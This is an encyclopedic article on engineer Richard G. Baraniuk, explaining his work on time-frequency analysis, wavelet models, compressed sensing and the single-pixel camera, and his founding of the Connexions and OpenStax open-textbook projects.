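# Richard G. Baraniuk: signal processing, open textbooks and generative AI

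## Education, posts at Rice and honours

Richard G. Baraniuk is a Canadian electrical engineer at Rice University in Houston, Texas, where he holds the C. Sidney Burrus chair in electrical and computer engineering. Other engineers know him mainly for his work on compressed sensing, a way of recovering an image or recording from fewer measurements than it has values. Students are more likely to know his work through OpenStax, the nonprofit publisher of free textbooks that he founded. More recently he has studied the theory of deep networks (the many-layered programs behind most current AI) and what goes wrong when image and text generators train on their own output.

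Baraniuk earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Manitoba in 1987, a master's from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 1988 and a doctorate, under Douglas L. Jones, from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 1992. At Illinois he divided his time between the Coordinated Science Laboratory and a group that worked on sound, according to *Richard G. Baraniuk, PhD*, a profile from Houston Methodist, the hospital whose research institute he joined in 2010. He then spent a postdoctoral year at the École normale supérieure in Lyon with Patrick Flandrin, a specialist in the problem Baraniuk's thesis had addressed.

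Published accounts differ by a year on when Baraniuk then joined Rice. Rice News' *Richard Baraniuk named to National Academy of Engineering* (2022) gives 1992, and the University of Illinois' *Baraniuk, Richard G* gives 1993. Both dates fit Baraniuk's own recollection in Kurp's obituary of Burrus, *Former engineering dean Sidney Burrus dies at 86*, that he accepted the job in 1992 and arrived in 1993, after his time in Lyon.

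### Time, frequency and the thesis

In engineering, a signal is a set of measured values that carries information, such as the air pressures in a sound recording or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Burrus, the Rice engineer who became Baraniuk's mentor, said in The Rice Thresher's *Dean Burrus wins award for electrical engineering work* (2008) that to process data, you first turn the signal into "a string of numbers".

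The standard tool for studying such a string is Fourier analysis, which rewrites it as a sum of steady tones. Applied to a recording of a melody, it shows how much of each pitch the whole recording contains, but you can't read from the result when each note sounded. Flandrin, in *Time-frequency and chirps*, described the method as exclusive, giving "time or frequency". A time-frequency representation tries to show both at once by mapping the signal's energy with time along one axis and frequency up the other, rather like a musical score.

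There are many ways to draw that map. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and analyses each one separately, which forces a compromise. If a window has spread $\sigma_t$ in time and $\sigma_f$ in frequency, then

$$\sigma_t\,\sigma_f \ge \frac{1}{4\pi},$$

so a window that fixes timing to about 10 milliseconds blurs pitch by at least 8 hertz. Near 1,000 hertz this does little harm, since neighbouring piano notes lie almost 60 hertz apart there. Two octaves below middle C they lie only 4 hertz apart and run together. The wavelet transform handles this differently. It uses wavelets, which are short, localised waves of different sizes: long ones for low frequencies and brief ones for high frequencies, so that the blur in pitch grows in proportion to the pitch itself. That suits some signals very well and others badly.

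Baraniuk (1992) tried to reduce this difficulty in *Shear Madness*. He objected that each existing method applied one fixed procedure to every signal, and that any fixed procedure is "satisfactory only for a limited class of signals". He proposed two ways around this limitation.

One was to let the signal determine the map. Baraniuk derived two representations that adapt to whatever signal they receive, by treating the choice of map as an optimisation problem and solving it for the signal in hand. (The obvious cost is that the computer has to solve a new problem each time.)

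The other solution was a new transform, which he called metaplectic. The short-time Fourier transform compares a signal with copies of one template shifted in time and frequency, while the wavelet transform uses copies shifted in time and stretched. Baraniuk used group theory, the mathematics of such shifts and stretches, to put both transforms in one framework that also allows other operations. An important one is multiplication by a chirp, a tone whose pitch rises or falls steadily. Multiplying a template by the chirp $e^{i\pi c t^2}$ moves its energy at time $t$ from frequency $f$ to $f + ct$, which slants the whole time-frequency map. Geometers call this slant a shear, which presumably explains the thesis's title.

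Baraniuk used this framework to build two new families of orthonormal bases (sets of building blocks with no overlap or redundancy) made entirely of chirps. These bases are of practical interest because chirps are common in nature. Flandrin's applications range from bioacoustics to turbulence and gravitational waves.

The University of Illinois describes Baraniuk as already well known in time-frequency analysis before he finished his doctorate, and places him among the top ten researchers in wavelet theory by 2000. That ranking comes from a notice for an alumni prize, so it may be generous. The same page also lists young investigator awards from two outside funders, the National Science Foundation in 1994 and the Office of Naval Research in 1995.

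### Wavelets and sparse signals

At Rice he moved from sounds towards images, and from choosing a good representation to modelling the numbers that come out of it. A small piece of a photograph is enough to show what those numbers look like. Take eight neighbouring pixels in a row that crosses from bright sky to a dark roof, with brightness values

9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1.

The Haar wavelet, the simplest wavelet, replaces each pair of pixels with their average and keeps half their difference to record what the average loses. The first step gives averages of 9, 9, 5, 1 and half-differences of 0, 0, 4, 0. Repeating the step on the averages gives 9, 3 with half-differences of 0, 2, and repeating it again gives an average of 6 with a half-difference of 3. The final average and all the half-differences (6; 3; 0, 2; 0, 0, 4, 0) are the wavelet coefficients, and reversing the steps recovers the row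 exactly.

Half of these eight coefficients are zero, and the proportion is much higher for longer rows. A row of 1,024 pixels with a single edge needs at most 11 non-zero coefficients, one for each of ten wavelet sizes and one for the overall average. A signal like this is sparse, meaning that when it is written in a suitable form, a few large numbers describe it and the rest are zero or nearly zero. The pixel values themselves are not sparse. Real photographs contain texture and noise, so their small coefficients are rarely exactly zero, but most photographs are nearly sparse in wavelets.

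Sparsity makes it possible to clean up a noisy picture with little computation. Noise spreads thinly over all the coefficients while the picture is concentrated in a few big ones, so a program can shrink the small coefficients towards zero and rebuild the image from what remains. This was standard practice by the mid-1990s, but it treated each coefficient separately and ignored the information in its neighbours.

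The sky and the roof show why it is wrong to treat the coefficients as independent. The three non-zero half-differences (3, then 2, then 4) all come from the same edge, seen at three sizes. A large coefficient at one size makes a large one much more likely in the same place at the next size down. Matthew Crouse and Baraniuk at Rice, with Robert Nowak at Michigan State University, set out to use this dependence. In a first conference paper, *Signal Estimation Using Wavelet-Markov Models*, they called the usual assumption of independence unrealistic and reported that dropping it could improve performance substantially. They gave the full account in 1998 in *Wavelet-based statistical signal processing using hidden Markov models*, where they also objected to the other common assumption, that the coefficients jointly follow a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution.

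Their alternative gives each coefficient a hidden state that nobody observes directly. In the basic version there are two states, "small" and "large", and the coefficient $w$ follows a narrow bell curve in the first and a wide one in the second:

$$p(w) = p_S\,\mathcal{N}(w;\,0,\sigma_S^2) + p_L\,\mathcal{N}(w;\,0,\sigma_L^2), \qquad \sigma_S \ll \sigma_L.$$

The mixture has the right shape for a sparse signal, with a tall peak near zero and long tails. The model represents dependence between coefficients through the states, which form a tree from the coarsest wavelets to the finest. Each state's probabilities depend on the state of its parent, one size up. If a middling coefficient in a noisy photograph has a large parent, it probably belongs to an edge and the program should mostly keep it. If its parent is small, as in the middle of the sky, it is probably noise.

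The model's parameters had to be estimated through slow, repeated training. Romberg, Choi and Baraniuk acknowledged this problem in *Bayesian tree-structured image modeling using wavelet-domain hidden Markov models* and proposed two versions with fewer parameters. A paper by Crouse, Nowak and Baraniuk won a junior paper award from the field's main professional society in 2001. Yet by about 2010 Baraniuk's biography at Houston Methodist described both hidden Markov models and time-frequency analysis as belonging to "a bygone era". He continued to use sparsity, however, which compressed sensing depends on.

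### Burrus, the chairs and the students

Burrus had joined the Rice faculty in 1965 and taught the university's first course in digital signal processing in 1968. He researched digital filters and fast ways of computing Fourier transforms. He also trained Baraniuk indirectly before they worked together, through Jones, the Illinois supervisor, who held three degrees from Rice. According to Kurp, Jones warned Baraniuk as he left Illinois that his guidance had been "merely a retelling" of advice from Burrus. When Baraniuk arrived at Rice, he learned that the way to succeed there was to "be like Sidney".

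Burrus's influence extended to education. Vetter (2020) describes him as an early advocate of technology in teaching. Burrus was dean of engineering in 1999, when Baraniuk launched Connexions, the online repository of teaching modules that preceded OpenStax. Burrus later worked on Connexions as Senior Strategist, according to a biography from IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university.

Before he became the C. Sidney Burrus Professor, Baraniuk held Rice's Victor E. Cameron professorship for many years. Rice celebrated the new Burrus chair, funded by Ann and John Doerr, on 18 November 2020, but Baraniuk did not take it at once. The university's obituary for Burrus, who died in April 2021, still gave Baraniuk the Cameron title. When Rice announced a prize for him later that year, Kurp called him the Burrus Professor in *OpenStax founder Baraniuk wins ‘Nobel Prize of education’*, so the change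 came in 2021, after the first days of April. Franklin's *At Rice, a new tradition puts a spotlight on faculty excellence*, which lists the university's prizewinners in Rice Magazine's Winter 2026 issue, still gives him the Burrus chair. The ASU+GSV Summit's *Richard G. Baraniuk*, a speaker biography for an education conference, also lists him as director of OpenStax and of SafeInsights, a research infrastructure for studying how people learn.

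Baraniuk's doctoral student Justin Romberg, co-author of the simplified wavelet models, finished in 2004, according to *Richard G. Baraniuk* on Neurotree, an online family tree of academics. Romberg worked with the mathematicians Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao on the results that launched compressed sensing. The National Academies' *Emmanuel Candès* (2026) recounts this collaboration from Candès's side. Three other doctoral students, Marco Duarte, Mark Davenport and Jason Laska, finished around 2010. India Education Diary's *Rice University honors Kevin Kelly and Richard Baraniuk* lists them among the co-authors of the paper on the single-pixel camera, the group's best-known hardware.

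### Honours

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) elected Baraniuk a Fellow in 2001 for "techniques for time-frequency and multiscale analysis", which covers his thesis and wavelet work. (A bibliographic database's entry, *Richard G. Baraniuk*, lists the citation under 2002 because new Fellows take up the title the following January.) In 2017 the US Department of Defense gave him a Vannevar Bush Fellowship, its award for basic research. In 2023 he delivered the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture, part of its series on mathematics and its applications.

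Baraniuk received the IEEE's Jack S. Kilby Signal Processing Medal in 2025. Rice News' *Richard Baraniuk honored with 2025 IEEE Signal Processing Medal* cites his work in "multiscale and sparse signal processing", which covers both the wavelet research the IEEE had recognised with his fellowship nearly a quarter of a century earlier and the work that grew out of it. Burrus, who won the same medal in 2009, was cited partly for signal processing education, while Baraniuk was honoured only for research.

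The IEEE had already honoured his teaching with its James H. Mulligan, Jr. Education Medal in 2015. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Richard G. Baraniuk* lists that medal among his research awards, apparently by mistake. *Richard Baraniuk*, a biography from the information standards organisation NISO, lists it with the prizes for his education projects, which fits the medal's name. He has won several other education awards, including the Harold W. McGraw, Jr. Prize in Education in 2021. A family foundation and the University of Pennsylvania's Graduate School of Education give that prize to people whose work is "making a difference in the lives of students", and he received it for OpenStax.

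Two academies elected Baraniuk for both his research and his work in open education. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which he joined in 2017, lists his contributions to compressed sensing first and his leadership of the open education movement second. The National Academy of Engineering, which elected him in 2022, cites his "development and broad dissemination of open educational resources" before his "foundational contributions to compressive sensing", another name for compressed sensing. Baraniuk told Rice News that the university had let him follow "two very different, almost diametrically opposed career paths", which he thought most other institutions would have made impossible. He also said that the honour would have been sweeter with Burrus there.

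## Compressed sensing and the single-pixel camera

An ordinary digital camera measures the brightness of every pixel, converts the picture to a form where it is sparse, stores the few large coefficients and discards the rest. Laser Focus World's *Compressive sensing enables single-pixel digital camera* puts the discarded share at 80% to 90% for a five-megapixel picture. Duarte, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *Single-Pixel Imaging via Compressive Sampling*, listed three inefficiencies in this process. The camera has to take all the samples even if only a few coefficients matter, compute every coefficient before dropping most of them, and record the positions of those it keeps.

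Compressed sensing avoids this by compressing the signal as it is measured. The device takes a small number of measurements, each a mixture of the whole signal, and a computer then reconstructs the signal from them. This matters a great deal when each measurement is slow or expensive, as in medical scanning, radar and infrared imaging, but makes little difference to a phone camera, whose silicon pixels cost almost nothing.

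### Solving for more unknowns than measurements

Write the signal as a list $x$ of $N$ numbers, of which only $K$ are nonzero. A measurement multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If $\Phi$ is the table of weights, with one row for each of the $M$ measurements, then the list of results is

$$y = \Phi x.$$

With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many signals fit the same results, so you need to use the fact that $x$ is sparse. (For a photograph, $x$ stands for the wavelet coefficients and not the pixels.)

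Suppose you know that only one of the four numbers in a list is nonzero. You can then recover the list with two measurements instead of four. The first adds the numbers, and the second adds them after multiplying each by its position in the list. If the results are 5 and 15, the nonzero number is 5 and its position is 15/5 = 3, so the list is (0, 0, 5, 0).

This method fails when the list has two nonzero entries. The list (0, 5, 0, 5) gives 10 and 30, the same measurements as (0, 0, 10, 0), so the method returns the wrong list and the measurements can't be used to detect the error. Distinguishing every possible signal with $K$ nonzero entries takes at least $2K$ measurements, so two nonzero entries in a list of four would require four measurements, as many as measuring each entry directly. Compressed sensing saves measurements when $K$ is much smaller than $N$.

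The obvious general method is to look for the sparsest signal that fits the measurements. But there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to place ten nonzero entries in a list of a thousand, and the answer can change completely with a little noise. The practical alternative is to look for the signal with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

$$\min_{x'} \|x'\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi x' = y.$$

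A computer can solve this quickly as a linear program. The older method, minimising the sum of squares, fails because it tends to spread a signal across many entries. In the example above it returns (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2), which fits both results but has no zeros.

The $\ell_1$ norm doesn't settle the example either, as it happens. The list (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5) also gives 5 and 15, and its norm is 5, the same as the right answer's. The weights are too orderly. With random weights the $\ell_1$ method recovers the sparse signal exactly, with high probability, provided that

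$$M \ge C\,K \log(N/K)$$

for some constant $C$. If $C$ were 2, a million-pixel picture with 10,000 nonzero coefficients would need about 92,000 measurements, less than a tenth of the number of pixels. Pictures that are only nearly sparse come back approximately.

The founding results of this theory came from researchers other than Baraniuk. Candès, Romberg and Tao (2006) showed in *Robust Uncertainty Principles* how to recover signals exactly from a small part of their frequency content, and the statistician David Donoho published *Compressed sensing* the same year. Rice University (2016) described Baraniuk as "an early contributor" to the field, which seems about right.

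### A short proof that random weights work

For recovery to be possible, no two sparse signals may give the same measurements, or nearly the same. The weights in the example fail this test once two nonzero entries are allowed: the difference between (0, 5, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 10, 0) is (0, 5, −10, 5), and both measurements of that difference are zero. Candès and Tao had found a condition that rules this out, the restricted isometry property. A matrix $\Phi$ has the property of order $K$ if there is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for which

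$$(1-\delta)\|x\|_2^2 \le \|\Phi x\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\|x\|_2^2$$

for every $x$ with at most $K$ nonzero entries. In plain words, measuring a sparse signal changes its length only by a limited proportion. Since the difference between two such signals has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, a matrix with the property of order $2K$ also keeps them apart.

Checking a large matrix for this property is impractical because it involves every possible choice of $K$ columns, but you can prove that a random matrix almost certainly has it. Baraniuk, Davenport, Ronald DeVore of the University of South Carolina and Michael Wakin of the University of Michigan gave a proof only a few pages long in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (2008).

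They start from a single fixed signal. Some random measurements of it come out too large and others too small, but the errors tend to cancel, and the chance of getting its length badly wrong shrinks exponentially as $M$ grows. Next they fix the positions of the $K$ nonzero entries and let the values vary. There are infinitely many such signals of length one, but a grid of at most $(12/\delta)^K$ points comes close to all of them, and a matrix that preserves the lengths of the grid points must roughly preserve the rest. Finally they count the possible positions, of which there are at most $(eN/K)^K$ sets. Adding up all the chances of failure gives at most

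$$2\left(\frac{eN}{K}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{12}{\delta}\right)^{K} e^{-cM},$$

where $c$ depends only on $\delta$. This is tiny once $M$ exceeds a suitable multiple of $K\log(N/K)$. So the logarithm in the rule is the price of not knowing where the nonzero entries are.

The result was already known, but the proof linked it to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem on squeezing a set of points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. Computer scientists already used the lemma for large databases. The proof also shows that the same random weights work whichever building blocks make the signal sparse, which the four believed nobody had shown before for weights of plus or minus one. An engineer can therefore build the measuring device first and choose between wavelets and some other representation later.

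### Using the shape of the sparsity

The proof allows the nonzero entries to be anywhere, but in photographs the large wavelet coefficients line up from one scale to the next, a pattern that Crouse, Nowak and Baraniuk had modelled in the 1990s. Baraniuk, Cevher, Marco Duarte and Chinmay Hegde brought that pattern into compressed sensing in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008), which appeared in a journal in 2010.

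In their main case, the nonzero coefficients must form a connected tree, so a coefficient can be nonzero only if its parent, one size up, is too. There are at most $(2e)^K/(K+1)$ such trees. This bound doesn't depend on $N$, so the number of measurements need only grow in proportion to $K$, without the logarithmic factor.

CoSaMP, an existing recovery algorithm, repeatedly estimates the signal, keeps its $K$ largest entries and corrects the estimate against the measurements. The four changed only the second step, keeping the best connected tree of $K$ entries instead. On a test signal of 1,024 values, 80 random measurements were far too few for either CoSaMP or $\ell_1$ recovery. From the same measurements, the tree version reached an error of 0.037, close to the 0.036 error of the best tree approximation computed from the full signal. In a larger simulation, it achieved near-perfect recovery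 from $3K$ measurements, while CoSaMP needed $5K$.

Those simulations used signals made of smooth pieces joined at sudden jumps, which suit the model very well. For signals that don't fit it at all, the guarantee requires the usual $K\log(N/K)$ measurements. Finding the best tree takes longer than sorting a list, although total running times were similar when there were few measurements.

### Building a camera with one detector

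Baraniuk's group built the single-pixel camera with Kevin Kelly's group at Rice. Kelly, Takhar and colleagues, in *A single pixel camera based on compressed sensing*, presented it to physicists in March 2006. It takes a picture as follows:

1. A lens focuses the scene onto a chip covered with tiny mirrors, of the kind found in projectors. The Rice chip had 1,024 × 768 of them.
2. A computer tilts each mirror one of two ways, following a random pattern. Mirrors tilted towards a second lens count as 1 and the others as 0.
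3. The second lens gathers the light from all the "1" mirrors onto one detector. The detector's voltage is the sum of the light from those parts of the scene, which makes it one entry of $y$.
4. The computer sets a new random pattern and the camera measures again, $M$ times in all.
5. A program searches for an image that fits all the measurements and has few abrupt changes in brightness, a close relative of the $\ell_1$ method.

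The mirrors and the lens thus do the multiplying and adding in $y = \Phi x$ with light, before any electronics are involved.

*Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count*, in What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences, reproduces an early photograph of a soccer ball. It has 64 × 64 pixels and took 1,600 measurements, about 40% of the number of pixels. By 2008, Duarte and colleagues had recovered a 256 × 256 image of a printed letter R from 1,300 measurements, about 2% of the number of pixels. A colour picture of a mandrill's face, the same size and taken in low light, needed 6,500, or about 10%. The mandrill is a better guide to how many measurements ordinary pictures need, since a black letter on white paper is about as sparse as a picture can be.

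The single-pixel camera could not compete with cheap silicon sensors for visible light, but silicon doesn't respond to most infrared light, and detector arrays made of other materials are expensive. The Rice group compared a $500 visible-light camera with a $50,000 infrared camera of similar resolution. A single-pixel camera reduces this cost because it needs one good sensor instead of many thousands. Half the mirrors point at that sensor during each measurement, so it also receives about $N/2$ times as much light as one pixel of an ordinary sensor, which makes the signal easier to distinguish from the detector's electronic noise.

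Some tasks can be done without reconstructing an image. In a simulation, the group used the raw measurements to decide whether a 128 × 128 scene contained a bus, a truck or a tank at an unknown position. Fewer than a hundred measurements were enough to do this well if the total exposure was long. With a fixed total exposure, adding measurements eventually made the results worse, because each one had less time to collect light.

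### What it costs in time and noise

That last result comes from the camera's basic weakness of taking its measurements one after another. At 5,000 patterns a second, a plausible speed for a modern mirror chip, the 6,500 measurements for the mandrill would take 1.3 seconds, long enough for a moving animal to blur.

Dividing the exposure also adds noise, because a shorter measurement counts fewer photons. In theory, an ordinary sensor array is much less noisy, since all its pixels collect light for the whole exposure. Duarte and colleagues also compared compressed sensing with a single detector that scans one pixel at a time. Under their worst-case formula, compressed sensing was guaranteed to do better only with fewer than about one measurement for every 192 pixels. In the laboratory, it clearly did better with one for every ten. They suspected that background current in the detector, which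 the formula ignored, had degraded the pixel-by-pixel scan.

Noise in the signal itself is harder to escape. Davenport, Laska and colleagues (2011), in *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition*, studied it in a radio receiver with John Treichler, an engineer at Applied Signal Technology, and Baraniuk. The receiver listens across 500 megahertz, of which the actual transmissions occupy at most 0.2. Each compressed measurement mixes in noise from the whole band, including the empty parts. When the program reconstructs the few frequencies in use, this extra noise ends up on top of them, an effect that engineers call noise folding. The loss in signal-to-noise ratio is about

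$$10\log_{10}(N/M)\ \text{decibels},$$

or 3 decibels every time you halve the number of measurements, which means twice as much noise relative to the signal.

This limit can be much stricter than the one set by sparsity. The group's specification for the receiver allowed a loss of 12 decibels, which permits about 16 times fewer measurements than usual. By the rule of thumb they quote for noise-free signals, sparsity alone would have permitted about 190 times fewer. Neither a better algorithm nor choosing each measurement based on the earlier ones can remove the loss. However, a converter that takes fewer samples per second can record each one more precisely, which partly offsets the loss. The receiver can then handle a wider range between strong and weak signals, and in simulations this range grew by about 5 decibels each time the sampling rate was halved. Compressed sensing is therefore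 better suited to receivers that mainly struggle with strong signals drowning out weak ones than to those that struggle with background noise.

### Scanners, patents and recent cameras

The clearest commercial use is in medicine. An MRI scanner measures an image's frequency content piece by piece, so taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. Siemens Healthineers (2017) announced in February of that year that US regulators had cleared its compressed-sensing technology, and that a moving image of the heart now took 16 seconds instead of the traditional four minutes. In a briefing published by SLMath (2017), a mathematics institute in Berkeley, Donoho cited two newly approved MRI products with speed-ups between 8 and 16 times.

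Siemens Healthineers licensed Rice's patented technology in 2017 to improve its MRI scans. According to Siemens (2017), its engineer Michael Zenge saw the potential of compressed sensing for MRI soon after joining at the end of 2006, and the company's own team spent nine years turning the mathematics into a product. Stanford University also filed a patent application for Donoho's method and offers it for MRI, among other uses. The 2008 camera paper has at least 1,669 citations in other papers and 63 in patents, according to India Education Diary.

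Single-pixel cameras remain mostly research instruments. Scheidt (2026), in *Single Pixel Imaging and Compressive Sensing*, credits Baraniuk and his co-workers with introducing the method in 2006, but traces its basis to "ghost imaging", a 1990s optical technique that recovers a picture from correlations in light intensity. Scheidt includes imaging the retina and focusing light through biological tissue among the current uses. *Parallel single-pixel imaging based on modulation region expansion and overlapping reconstruction* (2026) cites a camera that shows methane leaks in real time.

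Speed is still the main difficulty. When the mirrors change faster than the detector can respond, each reading contains traces of earlier patterns. Engineers usually try to remove these traces or buy a faster detector. *Real-Time Single-Pixel Imaging via Exploiting Temporal Mixing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that measures how the detector lags, treats each blend of patterns as a new pattern and reconstructs the image directly from the blended readings. The method produced better images with slower, cheaper detectors than faster ones produced when used in the normal way.

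Random patterns have also lost some of their appeal. When Scheidt reconstructed a small test picture with $\ell_1$ methods, a fixed set of patterns ordered from coarse to fine did better than random ones. *Learning Binary Sampling Patterns for Single-Pixel Imaging using Bilevel Optimisation* (2025) presents a method that learns the patterns from data.

### Learning to reconstruct

The other slow step is reconstruction, since $\ell_1$ recovery often takes longer than the measurements. Baraniuk's group began to use neural networks for it in 2015, when Ali Mousavi, Ankit Patel and Baraniuk trained one to turn measurements directly into images. Networks of this kind could run thousands of times faster than the best existing methods, with comparable accuracy. But there was almost no theory to predict when they would work, and each new set of measurement weights required training a new network.

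Metzler, Mousavi and Baraniuk (2017), in *Learned D-AMP*, tried to keep the speed without these drawbacks. They began with D-AMP, an algorithm that Christopher Metzler, Arian Maleki and Baraniuk had developed earlier. D-AMP starts with a blank image, then repeatedly adjusts it to agree better with the measurements and cleans it up with a denoising program. A correction term keeps the errors in each round looking like ordinary random noise, which denoisers handle best. *Learned D-AMP* "unrolled" ten rounds of this loop into a ten-layer network, with a trained neural network as the denoiser in each layer. The measurement weights are a separate, known part of every layer, so the same trained denoisers can be used with different weights.

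They tested it on seven standard 128 × 128 pictures, with one random measurement for every four pixels. The table compares it with the original algorithm using a hand-designed denoiser (BM3D-AMP), a slower method that exploits similar patches within an image (NLR-CS), and the same network without the correction term. Accuracy is in decibels, and higher is better.

| Method | Average accuracy | Seconds per image | Accuracy on a fingerprint |
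|---|---|---|---|
| Learned D-AMP | 28.5 | 0.6 | 18.1 |
| BM3D-AMP | 27.9 | 4.1 | 22.0 |
| NLR-CS | 28.2 | 146.3 | 22.0 |
| Network without correction | 21.7 | 0.5 | 17.6 |

The network is much faster than the older methods but only slightly more accurate. The correction from the original algorithm seems to matter a lot, since removing it lowered accuracy by almost 7 decibels (fourth row). Metzler and colleagues did not compare their network with other neural networks, and their formula for predicting its errors matched their experiments but had no rigorous proof.

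The older methods beat the new one only on the fingerprint. The denoisers had been trained on 400 photographs of ordinary scenes, which look very little like a fingerprint's fine, regular ridges.

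## Connexions, OpenStax and SafeInsights

Baraniuk began his second career in 1999 by launching the website Connexions. According to OpenStax, he was frustrated with a $300 textbook that taught the same thing as every other book on the shelf. He wanted to give his own students a better one that he could rearrange. He thought of books as "Lego bricks", he recalled in Physics Today's *Free textbooks and other open educational resources gain popularity* (2023). According to *Cheaper textbooks and better access for higher ed students*, a graduate student suggested following the example of Linux, the operating system that programmers around the world write together and give away. Connexions applied that idea to teaching materials.

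### Free to read and free to change

Much of what teachers find online is free to read, but copyright usually stops them from translating it, shortening it or handing out their own version. Open educational resources are teaching materials whose licence lets anyone use and share them free of charge and, in most cases, adapt them. In *Access. The Future of Education*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Baraniuk (2013) warned that the "open" in "massive open online courses" means only that anyone can enrol. Students in some of those courses were told to buy an expensive commercial textbook.

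In the mid-2010s every OpenStax book except *Calculus* carried a Creative Commons licence (one of several standard licences that authors can attach to their work) that required only credit to the source. The books now have a stricter licence, according to OpenStax's *Commercial use under the Creative Commons License*. Anyone who publishes an adaptation must use the same licence, and companies need permission to sell products built on the books or use them commercially in other ways. The change makes little difference to teachers.

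Baraniuk made his case for openness to a general audience in a TED talk in February 2006. He also helped write the Cape Town Open Education Declaration of January 2008, which urged teachers to share their materials openly and governments to make taxpayer-funded materials open. When he made the case to Congress, he cited cost but also said that commercial publishing shuts out people with something to teach, such as school teachers, community college instructors and engineers in industry, and that many books are out of date by the time they are printed. He also argued for translation and local adaptation, since no single text suits students in every language and culture.

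### From modules to whole textbooks

Connexions divided courses into modules, short pieces that could stand alone and that anyone could write. An instructor could take modules by several authors, edit and reorder them, and publish the result as a free online book. Creative Commons reported that Baraniuk planned "lenses" to help instructors choose modules. These filters would show only the modules that other users had found effective, for example, or that had led to better test scores. According to Campus Technology (2012), instructors could also lock one version of a book for a semester so that other people's edits wouldn't change it.

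By September 2013 Connexions held more than 22,000 modules and 1,300 online books, with contributions in over 40 languages, and millions of people used it every month. Yet the team had concluded as early as 2008 that it was not reaching most students. Baraniuk, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2017) explained in *Free is Not Enough* that the instructors who used Connexions most had the time and the personal wish to write their own materials. The team wanted to reach people like part-time instructors who learn a few days before term that they will be teaching a course. These instructors can't assemble a textbook from parts, and often have little need to, because the syllabus for college algebra or psychology hardly varies between colleges.

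OpenStax therefore asks instructors to adopt a finished book first and adapt it later, if at all. It pays authors a fixed fee to write whole textbooks that follow the standard order of topics, and other academics review them. The first, for algebra-based physics, came out in June 2012. Instructors also get the slides, test questions and solutions they would expect from a commercial publisher. Each new book costs $500,000 to $1 million to produce, and philanthropic foundations pay most of that.

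This model spread much further. When Bay View Analytics, a research company, surveyed US college teachers in 2021–22, 22% said they used open resources in their largest course, up from 5% six years earlier. The figure covers all publishers, but Bay View's director said OpenStax had "revolutionized" the market. Several OpenStax titles had risen to between third and fifth place in their subjects, and OpenStax said its astronomy book led its subject in the US.

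The explanation in *Free is Not Enough* comes from OpenStax staff, but accounts from instructors elsewhere support it. Some told Physics Today that the books are wordy and have too few practice problems. Instructors are free to fix both faults, but many never get round to it. Jonathan Perry, a physics instructor at the University of Texas at Austin, would like to modify a text, "but it's work and time". Some instructors do make changes. Physics teachers at Douglas College in British Columbia, for example, cut 30 chapters to 10 and added examples from Canada's First Nations.

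Connexions, renamed OpenStax CNX in 2014, ran alongside the textbooks until it closed in 2022. OpenStax said in its retirement notice that it was closing the platform because it had become outdated and the needs of students and instructors had changed. It moved most of the user-written books to the Internet Archive, a free digital library, but could not transfer a small percentage because of technical problems.

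OpenStax earns part of its income from printed copies, fees from companies that build on its books, and Assignable, a homework platform that starts at $15 per student per semester. When OpenStax temporarily made some online homework services free, Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, wished it would return to its roots and saw no need for Rice to make money from the service.

### Students reached and money saved

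In October 2025 OpenStax announced that it had saved students more than $3 billion since 2012. Rice University's *OpenStax surpasses $3B in student savings, grows beyond textbooks* gives the total as nearly $3.4 billion. The table compares this with the totals in Rice University's *OpenStax surpasses $1 billion in textbook savings*, Physics Today, Rice University's *OpenStax celebrates 25 years of transforming education* and OpenStax's 2026 impact page. The last column is the savings divided by the number of students.

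| Date | Students so far | Savings so far | Savings per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 million | $1.2 billion | $86 |
| July 2023 | 23 million | $2.0 billion | $87 |
| December 2024 | 36.7 million | $2.9 billion | $79 |
| October 2025 | 43.3 million | $3.4 billion | $79 |
| 2026 | 49 million | $3.8 billion | $78 |

On the same day in December 2024, Rice News gave a much lower student total, "over 25 million", in its report of Baraniuk's signal processing medal. Neither announcement defines its count. The larger figure does not seem to include Connexions users from 1999 on, because OpenStax's *Free Digital Textbooks and Teaching Tools* gave almost the same number, 36.1 million, for the period since the first textbook in 2012.

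The smaller figure, 25 million students, is probably out of date. Both announcements put savings at $2.9 billion, which is $79 per student for 36.7 million students and $116 for 25 million. OpenStax assumes almost exactly $79. The larger series grew by nearly 14 million in the 17 months after July 2023, although OpenStax now reports only 5.4 million students a year, so the method of counting probably changed in between.

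The assumed amount dates from 2018. A federal survey had found that the average undergraduate spent $555.60 a year on required course materials. OpenStax divided this by seven courses and lowered its estimate from $98.57 to $79.37, as *Welcome Change* on the blog e-Literate explained. The blog welcomed the change as "years overdue". It had long argued for using what students actually pay instead of the $1,220 to $1,420 a year that many campaigners took from college budget guides.

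Average spending already accounts for students who rent books, buy them second-hand or go without. But the method assumes that materials cost the same for every course. OpenStax chose large introductory courses with expensive books, so $79.37 may be too low for them. Spending on course materials had also been falling for a decade, and if that continues, a fixed figure will become too high. OpenStax may have allowed for this, since its latest annual figures ($374.3 million for 5.4 million students) work out at about $69 per student.

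Other organisations estimate different savings. SPARC (2018), which campaigns for open resources, used a national study to estimate savings of $116.94 per course. BCcampus, which supports open textbooks in British Columbia, reports a range because its original method wrongly assumed that every student bought a new book. At SPARC's rate, OpenStax's 49 million students would have saved $5.7 billion. The headline total is therefore good evidence that the savings are very large, but it could be off by a billion dollars or more.

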